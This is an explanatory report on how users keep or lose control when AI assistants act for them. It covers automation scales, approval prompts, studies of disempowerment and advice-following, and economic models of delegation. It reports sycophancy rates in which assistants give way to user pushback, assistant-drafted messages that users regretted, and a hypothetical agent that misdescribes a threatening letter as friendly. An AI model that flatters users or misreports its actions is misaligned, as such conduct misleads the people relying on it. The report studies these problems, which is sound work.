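# From Advice to Action: How Users Lose or Keep Control When AI Assistants Act for Them

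## What changes when an assistant acts instead of advising?

An AI assistant is a program, today usually built on a large language model, that helps people with tasks they describe in ordinary language. Much of its help is advice, meaning output that has no outside effect until the user acts on it. An answer to a tax question is advice, and so is an unsent draft email. Assistants can also perform delegated actions, which are acts with outside effects done on the user's behalf, such as sending the email, placing a trade or deleting a file. An agent is an assistant that can use tools, such as a mail account, a browser or a brokerage login, and take several steps by itself.

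In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper from August 2026, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi describe agent systems as increasingly deployed at scale, though they don't say how many people use them. They contrast a basic chatbot, which produces a single output in response to a query, with an agent, which works through many steps without direct human involvement and asks for approval along the way. The agent's user therefore has to supervise the software as well as get something done.

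### One letter, five arrangements

Several arrangements lie between pure advice and an agent acting on its own, and a single task can show how they differ. Suppose a landlord writes to tell a tenant that the rent will go up by 12% in the spring. The tenant thinks the increase is too steep and would accept half of it, but above all wants to stay.

When the assistant does the least, it only suggests points for the tenant's letter to the landlord, such as that the heating failed for three weeks in January, that similar flats nearby cost less, or that the tenant has always paid on time. The tenant still has to decide which points are true and worth making, write the letter and send it. If the tenant does nothing, no letter is sent, and a bad suggestion reaches the landlord only if the tenant includes it.

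If the assistant drafts the whole letter, the tenant can still stop any of it from being sent, but now has to check the text rather than compose it. Suppose the draft hints that the tenant will move out unless the landlord gives way. A tenant writing alone would have had to think of that threat and choose to make it, but now has to notice it in order to remove it. The letter is still advice, because it doesn't reach the landlord until the tenant sends it.

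In the next arrangement, the assistant drafts the letter and sends it once the tenant approves. This is the first of the five arrangements in which the assistant performs the outside act. The tenant's one remaining decision comes at a confirmation prompt, a request to approve or refuse a particular action before it happens. If the tenant refuses or ignores the prompt, the letter isn't sent.

An assistant could instead announce that it will send the letter in ten minutes unless the tenant stops it. The tenant can still prevent the letter, but only by seeing the announcement, reading the draft, spotting the threat and pressing the button within those ten minutes. If the tenant is on a train without a signal, the assistant will send the letter.

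Finally, the assistant may send the letter and report afterwards. It would normally do so under a standing permission, which the user gives once for a whole class of later actions ("deal with my landlord for me"). The tenant can read the report, or the trace (the fuller record of the agent's steps that the user gets to see), but can no longer stop the letter. The tenant can withdraw the permission before the next letter or write again to retract the threat, but a landlord who wants a new tenant may still choose to rely on the first letter.

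A veto point is a moment when the user can still stop an act before it takes effect. A tenant who writes and sends the letter herself passes several without noticing, because each pause over a sentence is a chance to stop. If the assistant needs approval before sending, one veto point remains, and the letter can't go out until she agrees. With the ten-minute delay, she can stop the letter only before the time runs out. If the assistant reports only after sending, she has no veto point.

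The approval prompt and the ten-minute delay give the tenant the same power on paper. They differ in what silence does. Under consent before action, which human-factors researchers call management by consent, the system may not act until the user approves, so an absent or distracted user blocks the act. Under action unless stopped, or management by exception, the system acts unless the user intervenes, and the same absence lets the act through. All the failures of attention that a busy person is prone to thus fall on the safe side under one rule and on the other side under its rival, at least where doing nothing is the safer course. (It is not always. A tenant who misses a deadline for objecting to the rise might have been better off with the delay.)

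Airline pilots have long worked with both rules. *Automation management strategies* reports a survey of 206 pilots on management by consent, management by exception and full automation. The pilots strongly preferred consent, and most often cited control as the reason. Their preferences shifted towards management by exception, where the automation acts unless stopped, when time pressure or workload was high or the task was of low importance. These are the stated preferences of trained professionals, and a tenant using an assistant on a phone may behave differently. But the same conditions are common in offices and households, which suggests why people who value control might still turn off the approval prompts.

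### Two scales of automation

Engineers were arranging systems along this kind of ladder long before language models existed. According to *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), research had traditionally assigned each task to either the person or the machine, and intermediate levels drew interest as a way to keep the operator involved. The best-known series of levels comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a review of how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. An operator can steer the arm directly or supervise while a computer does part of the job, and Sheridan and Verplank needed a way to describe the possibilities in between.

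Their scale has ten levels. *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the human factors design standard of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), gives a version in plain words that draws on later restatements of the scale. The table below paraphrases that version, with 1 as the lowest level, and applies it to the rent letter.

| Level | What the system does | The rent letter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The tenant writes alone |
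| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | The assistant lists every reply open to the tenant |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | It suggests a few points to make |
| 4 | Suggests one option | It drafts one letter |
| 5 | Acts if the user approves | It sends the draft on approval |
| 6 | Gives the user a limited time to veto, then acts | It sends after ten minutes unless stopped |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the user | It sends and reports afterwards |
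| 8 | Acts, and informs the user only on request | The tenant learns of the letter by asking |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the user only if the system decides to | The tenant hears about the letter if the assistant thinks it matters |
| 10 | Acts without human intervention | The assistant handles the landlord alone |

Level 4 is the last level at which the assistant only advises. At level 5 it acts if the user consents, and at level 6 it acts unless the user stops it. From level 7 upwards the user cannot veto the act, and levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the user finds out later. The ladder therefore measures both the user's power to stop an act and the user's knowledge of it, which can vary independently in a real product. One agent might ask for approval of every step in terms too vague to tell the user anything, while another might act without asking and keep a perfect log.

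A second problem with a single number is that it describes only the moment of decision, and much of the work usually comes before that. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can set each function anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic, and one system can combine a high level of automation in one function with a low level in another.

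For the rent letter, gathering information means finding the lease, the landlord's notice and the rents of similar flats. Analysis means working out whether the lease allows a 12% rise and how the new rent compares with the market. The choice is whether to accept, bargain or refuse, and in what tone. Carrying it out means sending the letter. A mail program that sends the tenant's own words at nine the next morning fully automates only the last function, and few people would feel it had taken over anything. An assistant that reads the lease, judges the rise lawful and recommends acceptance heavily automates the first three, but leaves the tenant to press "send". By the definitions above, only the mail program performs a delegated action, yet the tenant who follows the assistant's recommendation may have decided much less than the one who uses the mail program.

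Moving from advice to action changes the fourth function, and how much that matters depends on who did the other three. Agents tend to take over all four at once, and that combination deserves the closest look. Parasuraman and his co-authors proposed that designers judge any such combination first by how it affects human performance, and then by other criteria, including the automation's reliability and the harm its decisions and actions could cause. The FAA standard recommends that automation go no further than suggesting a preferred option for tasks with greater uncertainty and risk. A letter that could lead to someone losing their home would seem to fall under that rule, which would rule out any arrangement in which the assistant does more than draft it. However, the standard is meant for users who receive training, including in when to question the automation, and it gives no guidance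 on the many small errands for which people want an agent in the first place.

### When delegation becomes disempowerment

A lost veto does not by itself harm anyone. If the assistant sends exactly the letter that the tenant would have written, the tenant has given up a chance to object and saved half an hour. Telling this case from the harmful one takes some standard for the result. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, developed one for a study of 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. In their definition a person is situationally disempowered to the extent that

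1. the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate,
2. the person's value judgements are inauthentic to the person's own values, or
3. the person's actions are misaligned with those values.

In a footnote they extend the third part to actions taken on the person's behalf.

Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might lead this person to believe that the forest is degraded scrubland. It might instead pressure the person, who knows the facts, into the view that economic needs should come first. Or the person might see the forest accurately and want to protect it, but run short of time and ask an AI to draft a public comment. If the draft doesn't reflect that position, the action is wrong even though the person's perception and judgement are intact.

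The footnote matters a good deal for agents because, on this definition, users can be disempowered without doing anything themselves. The tenant who wants to stay, knows the lease and has not changed their mind about anything is still disempowered once the assistant sends a letter in their name threatening to leave. If the assistant then describes the letter as "a firm but friendly reply", the tenant also holds a false belief.

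The definition is also narrower than it may look. Sharma and colleagues use "values" to mean deep guiding principles, not preferences that apply only in particular instances, so an agent that orders the wrong printer paper has made a mistake but hasn't disempowered anyone. An unwelcome result isn't disempowerment by itself either, since the landlord may refuse a letter that expresses the tenant's wishes perfectly.

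Sharma and colleagues consider losing a skill disempowering only if the skill was integral to seeing the world accurately, judging it by one's own values or acting on those values. People who navigate by GPS may lose the ability to steer by the stars, but they are not less empowered on this view. Similarly, a tenant loses little by forgetting how to lay out a formal letter, but a tenant who can no longer read a lease may be unable to tell what an assistant is agreeing to.

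Choosing to defer is disempowering only if it leads a person to false beliefs, judgements that are not their own, or actions that do not fit their values. Children defer to parents, and adults sometimes enter relationships in which they cede authority. A tenant might let an assistant bargain for them because it will be less timid than they are, and be glad of the outcome. Sharma and colleagues see more potential for harm from deference when informed consent or adequate safeguards are missing.

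They distinguish this potential for disempowerment from actual disempowerment. A doctor has the potential to disempower patients because the doctor controls access to prescription drugs and shapes what patients understand about their own health. Whether the doctor actually disempowers a patient depends on whether the doctor acts in line with what the patient considers their own best interest. An agent with standing permission to write to the landlord is in a similar position, but without the ethical training that medical institutions require.

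### Real control

A user can have a stop button and still have very little control. In the rest of this report, "real control" means that the user can tell a bad action from a good one, can stop or change it in time, and does so often enough to affect the outcome. A tenant who can stop an assistant from sending threatening letters, but catches only one in twenty, doesn't meet the last condition.

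Aviation offers examples of the first two conditions failing. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2000), a US Air Force research report, describes a "responsibility-authority double bind", in which the human operator is responsible for a system but lacks the authority to take every necessary action. In April 1994, the copilot of an Airbus A300-600 on approach to Nagoya, Japan, accidentally engaged a mode that makes the aircraft climb away from the runway. The pilots were paying attention and kept trying to land, but they could not work out that the autopilot's trim was countering their inputs. The autopilot's design at the time also did not let them override it by pushing against it on the controls. The aircraft stalled and crashed, killing 264 people.

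Olson distinguishes three ways a machine can limit a pilot's authority, and each has a counterpart when an assistant acts for a tenant. First, the pilot may be physically unable to override the machine, just as a tenant cannot recall a delivered email. Second, overriding may demand more than the person is capable of, for instance when the machine's reasoning is too complex to assess. Few tenants can assess a paragraph of housing law. Third, the machine may be awkward to reprogram. In one study Olson cites, more than 75% of the problems pilots reported with overriding automation concerned reprogramming it rather than taking manual control. A tenant would have a similar problem with a standing permission that they could revoke entirely but not easily narrow.

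Olson's example of excessive complexity is a flight-planning aid that failed to consider the projected path of dangerous weather. Pilots often followed its risky suggestions, even though it only advised them and they were free to refuse. An advisory system can therefore also leave its users without real control, and any comparison with agents has to start from the fact that people often handle advice poorly.

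When an assistant acts instead of advising, three things may change. Users' veto may weaken, because they have fewer chances to stop an action or less time at each one. They may see the finished result but little of how the agent reached it. And they may check less as the agent keeps getting things right or keeps asking for approval. Mitchell and colleagues describe one form of this, approval fatigue, in which users face so many confirmation prompts that they stop paying close attention to what they approve.

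## How can advice disempower the person who follows it?

People can ignore bad advice, so advice is the natural baseline for judging agents. An agent that acts directly removes this safeguard, but how much that matters depends on how often people reject bad advice before acting on it. Sharma and colleagues searched conversations with Claude for signs that users were handing over too much. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) asked people weeks after they talked to a chatbot whether they had followed its advice.

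### Rating 1.5 million conversations

Sharma and colleagues took a random sample of 1,499,397 consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. To protect privacy, they had models rather than people read them. Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed conversations with little bearing on disempowerment, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user had malicious aims. That left 110,233, or about 7%. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each of these as none, mild, moderate or severe for "reality distortion" (false beliefs), "value judgment distortion" (judgements that aren't the user's own) and "action distortion" (actions that don't fit the user's values).

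The ratings measure the potential for disempowerment rather than actual harm, because a transcript seldom shows what someone deeply values. For actions, Opus 4.5 instead rated how much the user handed over to the assistant. Asking whether to send an email now or in the morning is mild. Users are rated moderate if they repeatedly ask what to do about something significant, or have the assistant write personal messages with little input of their own. They are rated severe if they outsource major life decisions or can't get through basic activities without consulting the assistant. A man who had Claude write an apology to his brother and sent it unchanged could therefore be rated moderate even if he meant every word.

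If a conversation reached at least the moderate level, Opus 4.5 also checked for signs that the potential had become "actualised", such as a user saying they regretted a message or describing something they had done because of a false belief.

To check these ratings, one person labelled only 50 conversations on seven scales, covering the three distortions and four conditions that might make them more likely, such as the user's vulnerability. Opus 4.5 matched 74% of the 350 labels exactly and came within one level on 96%, but on a four-level scale, one level is the difference between moderate and severe. It did worse on action distortion than on most of the other scales. In a separate test on 5,000 conversations, Haiku screened out about 12% of those that Opus rated at least moderate for some kind of distortion.

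### How common it is

The table combines rates from Anthropic's summary of the research with Sharma and colleagues' figures for actualised cases. All numbers are approximate shares of the whole sample.

| Kind of distortion | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Actualised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 0.048% (1 in 2,100) |
| Value judgement | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
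| Action | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 0.018% (1 in 5,600) |

Action distortion was the rarest kind of distortion at the severe level but the most common at the two lower levels. It was at least moderate in 13,172 conversations. Many people let Claude write or decide something important for them, though few let it run their lives.

Rates varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, though Anthropic's description of the chart puts it nearer 9.5%. The rate was about 5% each for health and for society and culture, and below 1% for software development, which accounted for some 40% of use. Rates also rose with the user's vulnerability, which was severe in about one conversation in 300.

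The severe rates are low enough for rating errors to matter. About 250 conversations got a severe rating for action distortion. If Opus 4.5 wrongly gave that rating to one in every 440 of the conversations it read, mistakes alone would account for all of them, and a check on 50 conversations can't rule that out. Haiku also threw out some relevant conversations, which would make the measured rates too low. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their results as high-precision estimates. It seems safe to conclude that severe cases of each kind are around one in a thousand or rarer, and that moderate ones are several times as common.

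Outsiders can't check the figures against the conversations. Guo, in *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*, quotes the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel on AI companies' reports about their own users: "There is no independent source to corroborate it." According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, the company has since let three research groups ask their own questions about roughly 250,000 conversations each from April and May 2026, but the groups received only summaries and counts. All these conversations are with one company's assistant. Other assistants attract different users and may answer the same request differently.

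The missing technical conversations are a bigger gap for a comparison with agents. An agent that deletes the wrong folder or overwrites a spreadsheet is doing technical work, which Haiku was used to filter out and which the rating scheme would mostly class as "none" anyway. Sharma and colleagues therefore provide a baseline for personal advice, but hardly any for the office chores that people give to agents.

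### Messages sent word for word

The clearest cases of actualised action distortion involve messages. In one group of about 50 conversations, users sent romantic interests, relatives and former partners messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on. Many regretted it immediately. They said things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition" (these are illustrations from the published summary, not verbatim quotes). Often the message had made a quarrel worse or led the other person to reject or block them.

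Other users asked for a script before nearly every message to someone they were interested in. Over 50 to 100 exchanges or more, Claude supplied the exact words, emojis and timing ("wait 3-4 hours"). The users sent the messages with little or no change and came back for the next one. Anthropic points out that users in such conversations ask for the scripts themselves and usually accept them with little resistance.

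All these users had a veto, since they sent the messages themselves and could read every word first. Their position seems much the same as that of someone whose agent shows a draft and sends it on approval. But the veto didn't give these users real control, because they couldn't tell that a message was bad until they had sent it.

Regretting a message doesn't prove that it was out of character, because people also regret messages they wrote themselves, and someone whose ex has just blocked them has a reason to blame the assistant. "It wasn't me" is better evidence than "I regretted it instantly", because it is about whether the message fit the sender and not just how things turned out. The summaries are also imperfect evidence. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), which includes guidance on the same analysis tool, warns that the tool's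 descriptions of groups of conversations sometimes "assume the worst". A label can therefore sound more severe than the typical conversation in its group. The size of a group is also a poor guide to how common a harm is.

The separate count of actualised action distortion, 0.018%, comes to about 270 conversations, or one for every 50 with at least moderate potential. Sharma and colleagues think this is probably too low, because it includes only people who told Claude, in the same conversation, that something had gone wrong. Someone who regretted a message in private, or never realised that it misrepresented them, would not be counted. For the same reason, they don't take the fact that they found no actualised value judgement distortion as proof that there was none.

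Users tend to like these conversations at the time. Sharma and colleagues applied the same ratings to more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. For each of the three kinds of distortion, conversations with at least moderate potential got a thumbs up more often than average. Conversations with signs that a user's actions or value judgements had actually been distorted got one much less often than average. Those in which users had adopted a false belief still got one more often than average, presumably because the users still believed it.

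These comparisons are rough because people who rate conversations aren't typical users and each rating covers a whole conversation. But they matter for using approval as a safeguard, because a user who likes a draft will approve it, and liking it seems to be poor evidence that they will stand by it later.

Ratings like these can also influence how companies train assistants. To test one of the models that Anthropic uses to score answers during training, Sharma and colleagues used 360 invented conversations designed to draw out disempowering replies. Picking the highest-scoring answers barely changed the share of disempowering ones. So while users' ratings appeared to favor such replies, this model's scores neither favored nor discouraged them.

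### Do people follow the advice, and does it help?

Most transcripts end before the user acts, so Luettgau and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, followed up with people afterward. In July 2025 they recruited 2,302 UK adults, broadly representative of the population, for a 20-minute conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Most participants discussed a health, career or relationship problem of their own, while a randomly chosen control group talked about hobbies or interests. About 95% came back two to three weeks later and reported what they had done.

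Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% in the control group, where the chatbot also made suggestions. Giving the model personal details about the participant raised the rate slightly, from 73.6% to 77.7%. These are self-reports, and some participants may have misremembered or wanted to please the researchers. The control figure also suggests that participants may have had to do little to count as "following" advice, since trying a tip about a hobby would qualify.

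In their trial, Luettgau and colleagues found no clear relation between the stakes of advice and whether people followed it. They measured the stakes by having a model grade the main piece of advice in each conversation for how consequential it was, how hard it would be to reverse and how long it would take, then combining the grades into one score. More than 60% of people followed even high-stakes advice. People were somewhat less likely to act when they rated the problem itself as very severe, but 62% of people with such problems still followed the advice. The trial didn't vary the stakes experimentally, and most of the problems were fairly minor, so it can't establish how people treat advice when a house or a marriage is at stake.

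The advice in this trial was mostly sound, so following it was usually not a mistake. A filter checked every reply and replaced any it flagged as harmful. A later review found that 0.09% of replies were potentially harmful, and without the filter, 22 participants would have seen at least one. The trial is therefore good evidence that people readily act on a chatbot's advice, but it can't show whether they would have spotted the bad advice, because they never saw it.

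The advice also left people no better off than a chat about hobbies. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem had slightly lower well-being than the control group, but the difference was gone by the follow-up. Participants who followed the advice improved more than those who didn't, but so did people who followed suggestions about their hobbies. Perhaps people who are ready to change something are more likely both to take advice and to feel better. Personal details helped a little here too, but not enough to raise that group's well-being above the control group's.

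Utrecht University's *How AI Shapes Our Security Decisions* reports early results from a pilot in which people trusted identical cybersecurity advice less when they thought it came from an AI. But trusting advice is different from following it, and people may resist a stranger's security tip more than suggestions about a problem they have just spent 20 minutes describing.

Resisting advice would be useful in medicine, where bad advice can do serious damage. The Oxford Internet Institute describes a randomised trial in which nearly 1,300 people tried to identify the condition in medical scenarios and choose what to do. Rebecca Payne, the doctor who led the medical side of the study, warned that language models can give wrong diagnoses and fail to recognise when someone needs urgent help.

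### What stands between advice and action

Roughly a quarter of the people who discussed a problem in Luettgau and colleagues' trial did not follow the advice. An agent with permission to act might have carried out all the advice that software could act on. The gap between advice and action is a valuable filter if people dropped the worst advice, but much less valuable if they dropped whatever was tedious or easy to forget. Whether people followed the advice had no clear link with the stakes, which gives some reason to suspect that tedium or forgetting was the cause.

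Delay, effort, a second opinion and rereading could each help a person catch bad advice before acting on it, but there isn't strong evidence for any of them yet.

Most participants in the trial followed the advice, even though they had weeks to think and were told to treat it with caution. But Luettgau and colleagues had no group that had to act at once, so they couldn't measure the effect of the delay. Waiting overnight might well have stopped Claude's users from sending some of the messages they regretted, but this is a guess, because Sharma and colleagues observed conversations without testing a pause.

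The effect of effort is just as hard to judge, because the time that advice would take was only one part of the stakes score. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) describes a more direct test of small obstacles. In August 2025 the team gave 3,793 adults in the UK and US four scenarios built around known biases, such as sunk costs, the tendency to persist with something because of what one has already spent on it. Some participants got no AI advice, some had to click to see it, some saw it by default, and some saw advice that encouraged them to reflect. AI advice could reduce the biases, but its effect depended on the design and on the bias. However, the study tested whether AI can correct people's mistakes, so it doesn't show whether small obstacles help people correct the AI's mistakes, as a safeguard against bad advice would need to do.

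A second opinion looks more promising, because it can bring in facts that neither the user nor the assistant has. Many people seem to go without one. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that, in a sample of about 38,000 requests for personal guidance, 22% of users mentioned having sought support elsewhere. The true share is probably higher, since some may not have mentioned it. Some users said they had turned to AI because they couldn't reach or afford a professional. In a survey for the price-comparison company Uswitch, *Five million Brits harmed by wrong AI advice* (2026), 43% of UK adults had asked a chatbot for personal advice and 18% had acted on such advice without a second opinion. This is weaker evidence than a trial, and neither source compares outcomes for people who did and didn't get a second opinion.

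Arguing with an assistant is not a very reliable way to test its advice. Anthropic found sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user, in 9% of guidance conversations where the user didn't push back and in 18% of those where the user did. The overall rate in relationship conversations was 25%. A user who objects to good advice may therefore talk the assistant out of it, then take its agreement as confirmation. Newer models may do better. Claude Opus 4.7 had half the rate of Opus 4.6 on relationship guidance, in a test that started from conversations where earlier models had given way.

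The remaining check is rereading, which takes a minute and is closest to what users are meant to do at a confirmation prompt. It should work best on errors the user already knows enough to recognise, such as a wrong name or date. The regretted messages were a different problem, because the person rereading the draft had just asked for it and was probably still in the same mood. A tenant who rereads a letter to the landlord will probably notice if the rent is wrong. A threat to move out is easier to leave in, because an angry tenant may like how it sounds and regret it only when the landlord accepts.

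## What is the power to say no worth, and when is it sensible to give it up?

The tenant who approves a threatening letter in anger wastes a veto. But the right to refuse can be worth little even to users who read every proposal, know what they want and refuse anything that would leave them worse off. Sometimes they do better without it. Economists have explained why for voters facing a school budget, managers listening to subordinates and boards overseeing executives. The application of their models to AI assistants and the household examples below are this reference's own.

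"Bias" here means any gap between what the agent aims at and what the user wants. It might come from a commission the agent's maker earns, from training that rewarded thorough jobs over cheap ones, or from a misread instruction, but the cause doesn't change the calculations.

### Take it or leave it

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) examines what happens when only one group may put a proposal to voters, who can accept or reject it but not change it. An example is a school superintendent, who may sincerely want to spend more on schools than most voters do. If voters reject the proposed budget, spending falls back to a level set by law, which may be zero. Voters therefore compare the proposal with that fallback rather than with the budget they prefer, so the superintendent asks for the most they will accept.

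Now suppose a user has a leaking gutter and would ideally spend $400 on the repair. Her agent collects the quotes and favors a $1,000 job, but it can book a job only if she approves. Having no repair is as bad for her as overspending by $400, so she will accept anything up to $800. (At exactly $800 she is indifferent, and Romer and Rosenthal assume that an indifferent voter says yes.) The agent proposes $800 and she approves. Her gutter is mended, but she is no better off than if she had refused, because the overspending cancels the benefit of the repair.

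If winter is coming and water is getting into the wall, leaving the leak unrepaired might be as bad for her as overspending by $700. She would then accept any price up to $1,100, so the agent can book its $1,000 repair. She is still better off than if the leak were left alone, but her veto has not changed what the agent books. Romer and Rosenthal write, "The worse the status quo, the greater this threat", so a veto protects a user less when she has a greater need to get something done.

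A user who can edit the proposal is in a much stronger position. If she can change the $800 repair to a $400 one and the agent has to book it, she gets the repair she wants however bad the leak is. But she has to know that a $400 repair exists, and she wouldn't learn that from a prompt offering only "approve" and "refuse". A second set of quotes from another assistant could also help, since the superintendent's power comes from being the only one who can make proposals.

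Romer and Rosenthal also found that voters can be better off if the superintendent may raise some money without asking them, a result they called "seemingly perverse and paradoxical." A small standing permission can strengthen the remaining veto by making refusal less painful. In the gutter example, suppose that every dollar short of $400 is as bad for the user as a dollar over, and that she lets the agent spend $200 on a patch without asking. If she refuses a bigger job, she now gets the patch, which is only $200 short of what she wanted. She will therefore turn down anything above $600, and the agent proposes $600 rather than $800. If she lets it spend $400 freely, she gets exactly the repair she wanted, because she will reject any larger proposal.

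These results depend on the agent knowing exactly how much the user will tolerate and on the user getting only one vote. If the agent guesses too high and proposes $900, she refuses and nobody fixes the gutter, so an unsure agent would have reason to ask for less. She could also refuse and tell it to try again. But an assistant that has read her messages about the damp wall may judge her limit rather well. Romer and Rosenthal had no test results in 1978, but they were preparing a test in Oregon, where school districts could levy an amount that depended on their 1916 spending without a vote. If the model is right, districts with a low 1916 figure should end up with higher school budgets, other things being equal.

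### Listening to an agent or letting it decide

The gutter's owner knew she wanted to spend $400. More often, people consult an assistant because they don't know what the job requires. They can ask for advice and decide for themselves, or let the assistant decide.

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled advice from someone who knows more than the listener and wants a somewhat different decision. In the model's equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing its behaviour alone, the adviser knows the exact answer but reveals only which of several ranges it falls in.

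Suppose the right amount to spend on a repair is between $0 and $1,000, with every amount equally likely. Call this amount θ, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The agent knows θ, but the user doesn't. If the user spends *a*, her loss is (*a* − θ)², the square of her error. The agent aims at θ + *b*, where *b* is its bias. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture slides *Cheap Talk* (2024) give these quadratic losses as one of the standard special cases.

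Suppose *b* = 0.1, so that the agent always prefers an amount $100 too high. It can't report the right amount and be believed, because if the user trusted its figures, it would gain by adding $100 to each. She would learn to subtract $100, so it would add more, and soon the exact figures would carry no information.

Two vague messages can still be credible, though: "less than $300" and "more than $300". A user who hears the first spends $150, the middle of that range, and one who hears the second spends $650. If the job really needs $200, the agent would like her to spend $300, which is closer to $150 than to $650, so it has no reason to exaggerate. If the job needs $300, the agent would like her to spend $400, exactly halfway between $150 and $650, which is why $300 divides the two messages.

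In general, each range is wider than the one below it by 4*b*, and the agent can convey *N* ranges only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1. The user's expected loss from advice is

1/(12*N*²) + *b*²(*N*² − 1)/3.

The first part is the error that would remain if all the ranges were equally wide, and the second is the error added because they are unequal. If the user lets the agent decide instead, it spends θ + *b* every time and her loss is *b*². The table compares the two. The typical error is the square root of the expected loss, converted back to dollars.

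| Agent's bias | Ranges advice can convey | Loss from advice | Loss from delegation | Typical error with advice | Typical error with delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 ($10) | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 | $57 | $10 |
| 0.1 ($100) | 2 | 0.031 | 0.010 | $176 | $100 |
| 0.2 ($200) | 2 | 0.061 | 0.040 | $247 | $200 |
| 0.3 ($300) | 1 | 0.083 | 0.090 | $289 | $300 |

Delegating is better for the user than asking for advice until the agent's bias reaches about 0.29, or $290. At a bias of $250 or more, the agent's advice can convey only one range, so it gives her no information and she might as well spend $500 without asking. Between $250 and $290, she still does better by delegating, even though the agent's advice would be useless to her.

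*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) shows more generally that a principal (the person with the right to decide) does better by delegating to a better-informed agent than by asking for advice, as long as their conflict isn't too large compared with the principal's uncertainty. When she delegates, her only loss comes from the agent's bias, but when she asks for advice, even a slight bias can keep much of the agent's knowledge from reaching her. At a bias of $10, her expected loss from advice is 33 times her loss from delegation.

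Dessein also found that keeping a veto over the agent's choice typically makes the principal worse off, even though she could choose not to use it, unless their interests are in extreme conflict. One plausible reason is that an agent facing a veto proposes what will pass rather than what the situation calls for, so she learns less from the proposals. A homeowner who tends to refuse anything above $500 may get a series of $490 repairs, including one to a roof that needed $900 of work.

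A spending limit can beat both advice and full delegation. Suppose the agent has a bias of $300 and the user lets it spend up to $700. It overspends by $300 on the cheaper jobs but can't do so on the expensive ones. Her expected loss is 0.054, compared with 0.083 under advice and 0.090 under unlimited delegation. Unlike a veto, the limit is the same for every job and doesn't require her to judge any of them.

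### When the case for delegation fails

These results rest on assumptions that AI assistants may not meet. The most doubtful is that the user knows the size and direction of the assistant's bias. Few people could say whether their assistant leans $100 or $500 too high on repairs, and the right choice depends on the amount. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026) point out in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* that the comparison can go either way if the size of the conflict depends on something only the agent can see. Advice can also be the better choice if the agent isn't fully informed or if the user has private information, as users often do. For example, the homeowner may be planning to sell the house in the spring and not have told the assistant.

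The model also assumes that the agent errs by the same moderate amount every time. In the $100 case, delegation never leaves the user more than $100 off, while advice can leave her $350 off. A real agent may be right 99 times and then make a much larger mistake, such as ordering a new roof she doesn't want. If such mistakes are possible, *b*² badly understates the loss from delegation.

The model also assumes that an adviser shades its reports whenever it gains by doing so. An AI assistant might report the plumber's quote accurately and still book too large a job because it has misjudged how much the user cares about money. Its advice would then be worth more than the model allows, and she should keep the decision. But a user who believes whatever figure the agent gives her will spend just what the agent would have spent, so advice and delegation leave her equally well off. *The Economics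 of Advice* (2011) models this variation with financial advisers who can't be sure how strategically sophisticated an investor is. Since most people in Luettgau and colleagues' trial said they had followed the chatbot's advice, many people may be closer to the trusting user than to the suspicious listener in the first model.

Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof tested the choice between advice and delegation in a laboratory. A "manager" had to pick one of three projects, but only a "worker" knew which of four situations they were in. In three of the situations, the same project was best for both. In the fourth, one project paid the manager 120 and the worker 10, another paid the manager 10 and the worker 120, and the third paid each of them 80. The manager could ask the worker for a message and then choose, or let the worker choose from the projects the manager allowed. The experimenters varied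 how likely the fourth situation was.

In theory, a manager who delegates should allow all three projects if the chance of agreement is above 70%, two if it is between about 52% and 70%, and only one if it is lower. Managers tightened the limits as conflict became more likely, but they often kept the decision themselves and relied on workers' messages. How often they did this was not clearly related to the risk of conflict. Workers nearly always told the truth when interests matched and distorted it when interests clashed, so their messages were more informative than the simplest version of the theory implies. This weakens the case for delegation among people, but not necessarily for delegation to software, because workers in the laboratory may have been honest partly because they disliked lying or expected some managers to take messages at face value.

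Confirmation prompts usually ask for a yes or a no. *Accept or Reject*, a theoretical paper about such decisions, shows that if the principal has no information of her own, an informative recommendation leads to the same outcome as delegation. The agent recommends accepting the good projects and as many of the poor ones as possible while saying yes still makes sense on average. In this model, the prompt therefore doesn't protect a user who knows only what the agent tells her about an action. For the prompt to protect her, she needs some information from elsewhere, even if it is only her memory of what she asked for.

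### Keeping the title and losing the decision

Getting that information takes time. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Shareholders have formal authority over a board, but top executives may dominate it, and those executives often rubber-stamp their divisions' projects. Each superior could refuse but often knows too little to have a reason to do so.

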